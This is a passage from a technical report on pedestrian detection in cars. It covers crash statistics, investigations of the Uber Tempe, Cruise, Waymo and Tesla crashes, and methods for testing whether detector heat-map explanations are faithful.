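A police report also doesn't record what the detector did. PARTS data show whether a car was built with PAEB, but not whether the driver had switched it off. If the car hit someone, the cause is as hard to identify as in a failed track run. When a crash was avoided, the system may have braked, or its warning may have made the driver look up. The data also can't separate crashes that PAEB prevented from those it made too mild to be counted as injury crashes. The 8.5% estimate therefore can't be converted into a miss rate.

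### Robotaxis

Robotaxis cannot drive without pedestrian detection, so nobody can compare otherwise identical cars with and without it. Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars, compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles (about 354 million km) up to the end of March 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. They had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, according to Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times.

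Such a percentage is based on a small number of crashes. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page also gives a 93% reduction, or 87 fewer pedestrian injury crashes. This implies that human drivers would have had about 94 such crashes over the same distance, and that Waymo had six or seven. If the figure of 94 is right, the true reduction, allowing for chance, is between about 85% and 98%. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so the result depends mainly on whether the human benchmark is fair.

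Waymo does the comparison itself, although the reinsurer Swiss Re has collaborated on some of the research. A peer-reviewed paper described by Waymo found a 92% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, about a quarter of the present total. Critics raise two main objections:

- Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark goes some way to meet this, because Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets, and takes them from the areas where it operates. It doesn't follow that the cars would do as well on a dark country road.
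- Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports. Waymo publishes its data and methods, and must report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check part of the count. They still have to rely on the company for much of the rest.

The benchmark is also an average of all human drivers, including drunk drivers and those in old cars. Waymo's figures therefore don't show how its cars compare with a sober driver in a new car with PAEB. Its 93% also isn't comparable to the 8.5% or 27% for PAEB, because people drove the cars in both groups behind those figures. A robotaxi's record might be due to better detection, lower speeds, or the absence of phone distraction.

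The mileage is still far too small to draw many conclusions about pedestrian deaths. Human-driven vehicles killed 6,516 pedestrians in the United States in 2020, over roughly 2.9 trillion miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths in 220 million miles is about 0.5. By the 3/*n* rule, even no pedestrian deaths over that distance would be compatible with a rate six times the national one.

### Complaints about needless braking

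Crash studies capture few false activations, because most false activations frighten the driver but don't lead to a police report. The main public record of them is NHTSA's database of complaints from vehicle owners. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS*, searched 440,999 complaints from October 2015 to May 2021 for the names of driver-assistance functions. They found 1,141 that mentioned one. About 270 of these mentioned automatic braking, and about six mentioned pedestrian detection.

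Six complaints in more than five years are weak evidence that PAEB hardly ever brakes for nothing. A driver whose car stops on an empty road often can't tell whether the detector took a shadow for a pedestrian or for a car, and may write only that the brakes came on by themselves. The keyword search would miss that complaint, and it would also count a complaint about a system that failed to brake at all.

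Official investigations can begin with very few reports. According to Land Line, NHTSA opened one in May 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, and it was still active in 2026. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* also describes a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after a false activation. The magazine belongs to an association of truck drivers that opposes compulsory automatic braking, and it treats the investigation as confirming their fears, although an unfinished investigation can't confirm them yet.

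Complaints can't show how often false activations happen, because nobody knows how many affected drivers didn't complain. Eighteen complaints would mean 18 false activations if every affected driver complained, but 18,000 if only one in a thousand did. Even a true count couldn't be converted to a rate per hour or per kilometre without knowing the time or distance driven. Some complaints may also be wrong, since a driver who never saw the pedestrian will think the car braked for nothing.

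To calculate a rate, an investigator would need a log of every activation, the distance the cars covered, and camera images showing what was in front of them. Only the manufacturers could supply all that, and only for cars that record it.

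## Investigations of crashes involving pedestrians

Police and insurance records can be used to count crashes, but they don't show what a car's software reported beforehand. Crash investigators can often find out, because automated cars log these outputs. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, determines the probable cause of an accident without assigning blame or liability. NHTSA investigates whether a type of car has a safety defect that would justify a recall. Companies sometimes commission their own reviews.

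### Tempe: detected from 107 metres

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, which used lidar, radar and cameras. The system did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped, while an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and step in if anything went wrong. The road was dry and had working street lights, and Herzberg was not at a pedestrian crossing.

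NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected the pedestrian. Every later classification of her in the report's table came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path and response |
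|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
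| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |

Detection in the narrow sense worked, since the radar detected Herzberg when the car was 107 m away and the car needed about 35 m to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier. A car with cameras alone might have had much less time, because she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 s before the impact.

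### Every new label erased her movement

Uber's system predicted where an object would go by combining the object's past positions with a goal typical of its class. It usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it could give a bicycle the same goal. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the positions it had recorded before the change.

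Each time the label changed, the system therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for the system to register some movement, it predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

The system would have predicted a collision in time to stop if it had kept Herzberg's earlier positions and extended them in a straight line, a much cruder method that SMIRK uses. When the car was 74 m away, 3.9 s before the impact, she had just entered the lane to the left of the car's. The lanes are 4.1 m wide, so she had about 6 m to go to the middle of the car's lane, which takes 4 s at a walking pace of 1.5 m/s.

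Even if the system had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it assigned pedestrians that goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it classified them as a pedestrian continuously.

### The second before braking

Based on the logged speeds, Herzberg was about 22 m ahead when the system recognised the emergency. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s², at which the car needed about 27 m to stop. If an emergency required harder braking than the limits allowed, the system delayed braking for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real and the operator could take over. No alarm alerted the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision.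 Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if harder braking would have softened the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. Designers of PAEB make a similar trade-off and rely on the driver to be attentive.

Removing only the delay would not have helped much. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the system needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum permitted braking. Even if it had started braking at once, the car would still have hit her at somewhere between 50 and 55 km/h under these two limits. Without them, the car could have braked at the 0.92 g that police measured on that road and stopped in about 21 m, almost exactly the distance left. The faulty predictions contributed more to the crash than the delay did, because they had already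 used up more than four seconds.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted PAEB system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was controlling the car. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its PAEB began braking 1.4 s before the original moment of impact. In 17 runs the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 16 km/h. These results are probably optimistic, since Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about 70 km/h, the highest speed at which PAEB worked. The NTSB also reports that PAEB could cut the car's speed by at most 45 km/h, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 16 km/h. However, Thatcham Research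 in Britain repeated the scenario on a track, using a dummy with a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

### The operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about 6 s before the impact and up again about 1 s before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 s afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but its log showed no interaction at the time, and the streaming records showed the programme playing throughout the trip.

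Police tested what an attentive driver could have seen by placing an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle on the same road at night. A colleague driving slowly towards her could see her from 194 m away. The colleague presumably knew where to look, but 194 m leaves a large margin. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and start braking.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

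Putting the operator first among the causes is debatable. Uber had designed the system to depend on a person in emergencies the system couldn't handle, so Uber had to keep that person alert. Instead, about five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. The NTSB itself cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

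Detection was the only stage between the sensor and the brakes that worked. Classification, prediction and the braking response failed, and so did human supervision. Tracking also failed, because the system followed Herzberg until the impact but didn't use its record of her earlier positions.

### San Francisco: the car moved again

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 m, according to Luu's notes on the lawyers' report about the crash. She was injured but survived.

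Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the human-driven vehicle hit her. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors the software made afterwards: it failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position.

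The second error had the worst consequence. Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response* quotes Exponent as saying that the software classified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a danger to others, but it can kill a person who is under the car.

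The main failure was in how the car responded after the collision, because its system misinterpreted what had just happened. There was no driver in the car to get out and look. The image benchmarks and track tests described earlier would not have exposed this problem, because they don't examine what a car does after it hits someone.

The dispute over what Cruise told regulators is separate from these technical findings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise says it tried to send regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but only part of it got through because of internet problems (Electrek, 2024). Quinn Emanuel called it "fundamentally flawed" to rely on a video instead of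 telling regulators all the relevant facts, which Cruise could have done even if the connection failed.

Exponent's review is weaker evidence than the NTSB's report on Tempe because Cruise chose the reviewer and, according to Stanford CIS (2024), the published version is heavily redacted. The findings are unfavorable to Cruise's software, which makes them easier to believe, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind them. Press summaries may also be unreliable. Luu compared five news stories with the lawyers' report and suspected that four were by reporters who hadn't read it.

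### Santa Monica: a child between two cars

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car, which had been travelling at 27 km/h, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

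The NTSB had not determined a cause when it released this account in March 2026, so no type of failure has been established. The car braked, so its software presumably detected something. The queue may have hidden the girl until it was too late to stop, as in the track test where a child dummy comes out from behind parked cars. But she came from the car's left and hit its right side, so she had crossed most of the car's width in front of it before the impact.

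NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), five days after the crash to find out whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, including whether it had kept to the speed limits. The limit at the point of impact was 40 km/h, but a 24 km/h zone ended about 12 m before it. The NTSB's account doesn't include the car's speed as it left that zone.

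A small difference in speed can determine whether the car hits a pedestrian. With the same braking assumptions as before, the car needs 6.2 m to stop from 24 km/h and 7.4 m from 27 km/h. If a child were 6.2 m ahead, the slower car would stop just before reaching her, while the faster one would hit her at about 16 km/h. These figures are illustrative, since neither agency has said how far away the girl was when the car could first detect her.

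NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB places it in the queue. The NTSB's version is probably right because it comes from video. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), which summarises a magazine article, gives an impact speed of under 10 km/h and attributes it to federal officials. Neither agency's document gives an impact speed, so the figure should count as unconfirmed for now.

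### Tesla: cameras that can't see well

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. It detects pedestrians and other traffic with cameras alone. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating four crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, according to the agency's opening document, which Electrek quotes.

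The investigation concerns a function in Tesla's FSD software that should detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, an engineering analysis, which covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software failed to recognise the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

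NHTSA wrote that these data "raise concerns", which is not a finding that the cars have a defect. Neither this notice nor the one closing the earlier stage describes the software's output about the pedestrian. The software may have missed the person, detected them late or predicted their path wrongly. The alleged failure is mainly one of supervision, because drivers are supposed to make up for the software's weaknesses but may get no sign that it has stopped detecting its surroundings properly.

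Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021 and introduced the visibility check at that time. It started work on an improved version the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a new way of processing camera signals had eliminated the glare problem. When NHTSA closed the earlier stage of its investigation nearly a year later, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the updated visibility check or which cars had it.

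In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request for information. In it, the agency asked for an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The title suggests that somebody at Tesla valued radar, but it is not evidence of what the document contains. NHTSA later gave Tesla more time to answer some of the questions.

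### What the logs explained

The Tempe investigation succeeded because the NTSB could study time-stamped logs together with the software's design. The log showed that the system reclassified Herzberg 2.6 s before the impact, and the design showed that a new class made the system ignore her past movement. Reconstructions then tested whether a driver could have seen her and whether the factory brakes might have worked. Interviews were less reliable about the last few seconds, as the operator's account of the tablet shows, but they established that Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

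The NTSB's description and analysis of Uber's system don't explain why the classifier took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle, then an unknown object and later a bicycle. One passage attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but in the NTSB's own description of the software, crosswalks affect the predicted path, not the class. The official documents on the Waymo crash and the two March notices on Tesla don't explain a network's output either, which is unsurprising because they open an investigation or give an interim account.

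Uber could fix a great deal without such an explanation, because its changes help regardless of what caused the misclassification. It changed the system to keep an object's past positions when the object's class changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast and left Volvo's PAEB switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 m away and braked in time.

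That simulation is weak evidence of how the revised software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber made the revisions knowing every detail of the crash. Unlike the logs, an explanation of the classifier might have helped engineers predict which other pedestrians it would misclassify, such as someone pushing a pram or a shopping trolley.

Investigators also depend on the company under investigation for the logs. The NTSB could check Uber's data on the car's speed against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed, but it had no second source for the classifications. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes some went unreported as a result.

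The public usually learns less about a crash than investigators do. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points to redactions in the federal records of crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly on. Without logs, it can be uncertain whether the systems were on at all. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) reports that when a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the main evidence that FSD was on came from the driver, who said he had been asleep.

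### Cases chosen because someone was hit

Investigations give detailed causes but no failure rates, because they start from crashes. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. On many of those trips, the system may have changed how it classified pedestrians without causing harm, because nobody was in the car's path or because the operator braked. Only logs from uneventful trips could show how often this happened, or how often the operator was distracted. About 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 s without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened.

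Past crashes also gave Uber little indication of the danger to people crossing the road. Over the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, none of which involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Uber still had good reason to worry, because its design documents showed that the software did not assign a goal of crossing to people outside crosswalks, and its operators regularly saw people cross there.

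## Heat maps that explain a detection, and tests of their faithfulness

The logs from Tempe don't show what in the sensor data led to each software output. For detectors that use camera images, engineers try to find this out with saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of the image influenced the output. Some methods calculate the map from values inside the network, while others cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. Researchers also test whether the maps are faithful, meaning that they match what the network used to produce the output.

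### Grad-CAM in a pedestrian underpass

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) uses the network's internals. An image network has layers that search the image for visual patterns. Each pattern has a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last of these layers. For each one, it calculates how much the score for a chosen class, such as "pedestrian", would rise if the numbers in the map rose slightly. This sensitivity, the gradient, gives the feature map its weight:

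heat at a point = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ

Here A₁ to Aₖ are the values of the feature maps at that point, and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. The software sets negative totals to zero and stretches the coarse result over the image.

Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues (2021), in *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps*, tried this with a fixed camera in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. Their network was a classifier that labelled each whole image as pedestrian, dog walker, bicyclist or empty, rather than drawing boxes. The team labelled about 2,200 daytime images by hand, and the network classified 80% of 110 daytime test images correctly.

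Some maps looked sensible. For one bicyclist, the heat lay around the front wheel, the saddle and the rider's upper leg. The most useful map came from a mistake at night, outside the network's operational design domain. The network labelled a pedestrian at the far end of the underpass as a bicyclist, with 93.0% confidence, and the heat ran along the whole kerb. Borg and colleagues went back to the training images and found that many of the bicyclists were far down the underpass, and that several images showed a dark puddle along the kerb. They suspect that the network had learned to associate the puddle with bicycles, and that it responded to the sharp shadows at night as if they were water.

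This explanation is plausible, and no one would have guessed it from an accuracy figure. But the team reports no experiment to confirm it, such as brightening the shadow and running the network again. Another of their maps, averaged over the whole test set, shows heat in the top right corner and high on the left wall. They found nothing in the training images to explain this heat and call it another sign of bias, but Grad-CAM itself could have produced it.

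Borg and colleagues also proposed an automatic check, which they had not yet built. Software would compare the hot pixels with a hand-drawn box around the person, and the network would fail if the two didn't overlap, even if its label was right. In one of their images, the network correctly reported a pedestrian with 98.9% confidence, but the hot pixels lay outside the person's box.

Passing such a check wouldn't prove much, because a method that merely traces strong edges will often put heat on the person, whatever the network relies on. A heat map can also fail the check without being wrong, because a pram or a wheelchair just outside the box can be good evidence that a person is there.

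Grad-CAM also suits detectors less well than classifiers. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to YOLOv3, an older relative of SMIRK's network, and it highlighted every object of a similar kind. An engineer who wants to know why the detector found one pedestrian would see the other pedestrians highlighted too.

### Covering the image piece by piece

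Petsiuk and colleagues proposed D-RISE (detector randomized input sampling for explanation) instead, which needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It starts from one detection, the target, and lays a coarse grid over the image. It then makes thousands of copies of the image, blacking out a random selection of grid cells in each, and runs the detector on every copy. The response to a copy *x* is

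f(x) = the largest value of (overlap with the target box × confidence score) among the reported person boxes.

If the detector reports no person, the response is zero. (This is a simplified form from a later audit. The original also compares the probabilities of all classes and, for some detectors, includes a separate score for whether the box holds any object.) D-RISE then adds up the masks, giving more weight to those with a strong response:

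heat map = (f₁M₁ + f₂M₂ + … + f_N M_N) / (N × p)

Each mask M has a 1 where the image stays visible and a 0 where it is black. N is the number of masks, and p is the chance that a cell stays visible.

A grid of four cells is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a person fills the left half of an image, with the upper body in the top left cell and the legs in the bottom left. The top right cell shows a wall and the bottom right shows road. The detector reports the person with a confidence of 0.8 when the whole image is visible. In practice the masks are random, but this example uses the six masks that leave exactly two cells visible.

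| Visible cells | Overlap × confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Upper body, legs | 1.0 × 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Upper body, wall | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Upper body, road | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Legs, wall | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Legs, road | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Wall, road | No box | 0 |

The upper body is visible in the first three masks, whose responses add up to 1.40. Dividing by N × p = 6 × 0.5 = 3 gives 0.47. The same sum for each cell gives the heat map:

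| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.47 (upper body) | 0.13 (wall) |
| Bottom | 0.33 (legs) | 0.13 (road) |

The map ranks the cells correctly. The wall has no effect on the detector but still gets a value of 0.13, because it was sometimes visible together with part of the person, so only the differences between the cells' values are meaningful.

*BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023) avoids this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result fairly among its contributors. The rule averages what a cell adds over every order in which the cells could appear. The upper body adds 0.30 if it appears before the legs and 0.70 if after, so its value is 0.50. The legs get 0.30, and the wall and the road get nothing. The values add up to the full response of 0.80. An exact calculation for an 8 × 8 grid would need about 18 billion billion masks, so *BSED* approximates it with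 random ones.

They also show that a D-RISE map can change considerably depending on how much of the image the masks leave visible. The best setting may differ between objects, so two engineers could get different maps of the same detection.

Black masks can also be misleading on dark roads, where PAEB most needs explaining. A black patch over a pedestrian's coat changes a daylight image a great deal, but it hardly changes a night image if the coat is dark. The map may then show that the coat doesn't matter even if the detector relies on its faint outline.

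### Taps, ski poles and a blue dot

The best evidence that D-RISE maps can expose reliance on the background comes from an experiment in which Petsiuk and colleagues added the background cue themselves. They placed a coloured dot at one corner of the box around every fire hydrant and every stop sign in a large set of training photographs, then trained a YOLOv3 detector on them. On photographs without dots, the detector's average precision fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, so it relied partly on the dots.

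They then moved the dot around in test images. When it lay well away from the hydrant, the detector sometimes reported a second hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a map that merely looks reasonable. But Petsiuk and colleagues show only a few such images and don't report how often the map highlighted the dot. A small bright dot is also easier to find than the things a pedestrian detector might wrongly rely on, such as crossing stripes or the general look of a pavement.

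D-RISE also found detectors relying on the background where nobody had planted that bias. Average maps for sinks had heat above the sink, where the tap usually is, and some maps for skis had heat on the ski poles. For people, the upper body mattered most on average. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding the legs in street images hurt detection more than hiding the head. The two studies used different detectors and photographs, so an average map from everyday snapshots is a poor guide to what a detector relies on in traffic.

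### Deleting the hottest pixels

Outside such experiments, nobody knows what the right map would be. The usual substitute is the deletion test, which removes pixels, hottest first, and tracks how fast the detector's response falls. If the map is faithful, removing the first few pixels should destroy the detection. The score is the average height of the response curve, and lower is better.

In the four-cell example, blacking out the upper body and then the legs lowers the response from 0.80 to 0.10 and then to 0. The score is the average height of the curve up to this point, where half the image is gone, and it equals 0.25. A bad map that ranked the wall and the road first would leave the response at 0.80 throughout and score 0.80. The insertion test instead adds pixels to an empty image, hottest first, so a higher score is better.

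Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on YOLOv3 with photographs of everyday objects:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.044 | 0.562 |
| Plain gradients | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.405 |

D-RISE came first on both tests, though it beat plain gradients by only a tiny margin on the deletion test. The tests also favour D-RISE because it builds its map by hiding parts of the image, much as the tests do.

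A detector was probably never trained on street images with blacked-out patches, so its response may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence for a person is gone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that the outcome depends on the size of the patches and what replaces them, and that filling them with a fixed value can distort the comparison.

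### Scrambling the network

Another test is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, which erases everything the network has learned, and draw the map again. If the map looks the same, it can't have shown what the network had learned. When researchers first ran this sanity check on image classifiers, some popular heat-map methods failed it.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) extended the check to three detectors and two methods that use the network's internals. Guided backpropagation traces a result back through the layers and keeps only the positive signals. Integrated gradients fades the image in from a blank one and adds up the gradients along the way. The study also tested a smoothed version of each method, which averages the maps of several slightly noisy copies of the image.

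They scrambled the weights in stages and judged by eye how the maps changed for 15 detections. The maximum score is 7, and a high score means the map changed as it should. The smoothed versions scored the same as the plain ones.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Faster R-CNN did worst because guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after the scrambling. SSD512 lost points because its maps still traced edges in the image when nothing the network had learned was left.

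It is unclear which of these results count as passes. Padmanabhan and colleagues write at one point that all the methods pass, because every map changed to some extent, and elsewhere that Faster R-CNN fails. They conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both this check and a second one, which compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels. But they ran the second check only on a version of SSD that detects rubbish in sonar images, not on EfficientDet-D0, and no method failed it.

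The same team had already compared these detectors and methods with deletion and insertion tests in *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), and found that SSD512 had the most faithful explanations overall, whichever method they used. The two rankings conflict because the tests measure different things. A map scores well on deletion if it finds pixels that the detector can't do without, while scrambling only detects maps that would look the same for any network. A carmaker that reported only one test could choose the one that suited its detector.

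Neither study tested D-RISE or Grad-CAM. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE maps become unintelligible when they scramble the detector, but give no figures. D-RISE was almost certain to pass this test, because it uses only the detector's outputs, and a scrambled detector's outputs are meaningless.

### One detector, two sets of streets

All these tests used everyday photographs or sonar images. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, examined explanations of pedestrian detections from moving cars. Florez-Zela applied one fixed detector, YOLOv8s, to two collections of driving videos, PIE and JAAD, to test whether its explanations are equally faithful on both.

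He sampled 6,000 annotated pedestrians from each collection and kept those for whom the detector reported a matching box. From these he drew 300 per collection, 100 each from the lowest, middle and highest third by confidence. For each person, he cropped the image to about three times the height and width of the person's box and ran D-RISE five times, each time with 2,000 new masks on an 8 × 8 grid, for a total of 10,000 detector runs. He then ran the deletion test on the crop.

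| Dataset, confidence | Response before deletion | Deletion score | Score ÷ response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

Lower scores are better, but the score is the height of a curve, and a weak detection's curve starts low and stays low. If every response in the four-cell example were half as strong, the same map would score 0.125 instead of 0.25 and look twice as faithful. The low scores in the third column therefore don't show that the detector's weakest detections, which are the dangerous ones, have the most faithful explanations.

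The deletion score rose with the response before deletion, with a rank correlation of 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 over both. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by dividing one average by the other, which removes most of the trend. For his main result, Florez-Zela compared PIE and JAAD only among detections of similar strength instead of using such a ratio, which becomes unstable when the response is close to zero.

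| Response before deletion | Detections (PIE / JAAD) | PIE score minus JAAD score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 / 76 | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 47 / 40 | 0.034 | 0.013 to 0.055 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 69 / 61 | 0.043 | 0.023 to 0.063 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 122 / 81 | 0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 32 / 42 | 0.011 | −0.013 to 0.034 |

In the three middle groups, the explanations were less faithful on PIE than on JAAD, and the difference is probably not due to chance. The gaps are large compared with the average score of 0.112. So a carmaker that has shown its heat maps to be faithful on one city's streets can't assume they will be faithful on another's, even with the same detector.

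The cause of the gap is uncertain. The maps may really be worse on PIE, or people in PIE may be harder to erase with black patches. Florez-Zela lists differences in size, occlusion and light as possible causes, but had too few detections to separate their effects. He also warns against treating the gaps as safety margins.

He also compared D-RISE with EigenCAM, which runs the network only once and draws its map from the strongest overall pattern in one layer's values. EigenCAM scored 0.350, far worse than D-RISE. Its scores also rose with the strength of the detection (correlation 0.74), so the problem lies in the deletion test and not just in D-RISE.

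According to the preprint's text, the test removed up to half of each crop, but the table of settings gives 30%. The comparison between PIE and JAAD probably still holds, since both went through the same procedure, but the scores depend on the limit. If the response reaches zero by the time 30% of the crop is removed, the score is 1.67 times as high with a limit of 30% as with a limit of 50%. Florez-Zela has published his code, so others can check which figure is right.

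### Maps in a moving car

D-RISE is too slow to use while the car is driving because it runs the detector thousands of times. With 5,000 masks, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 s per image for YOLOv3 and 170 s for Faster R-CNN.

*Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) presents a faster method called INCX, which runs D-RISE on the first frame only. It then tracks the object's box and moves and scales the first heat map to match. In each new frame, it blacks out everything except the hottest pixels and checks that the detector still finds the object.

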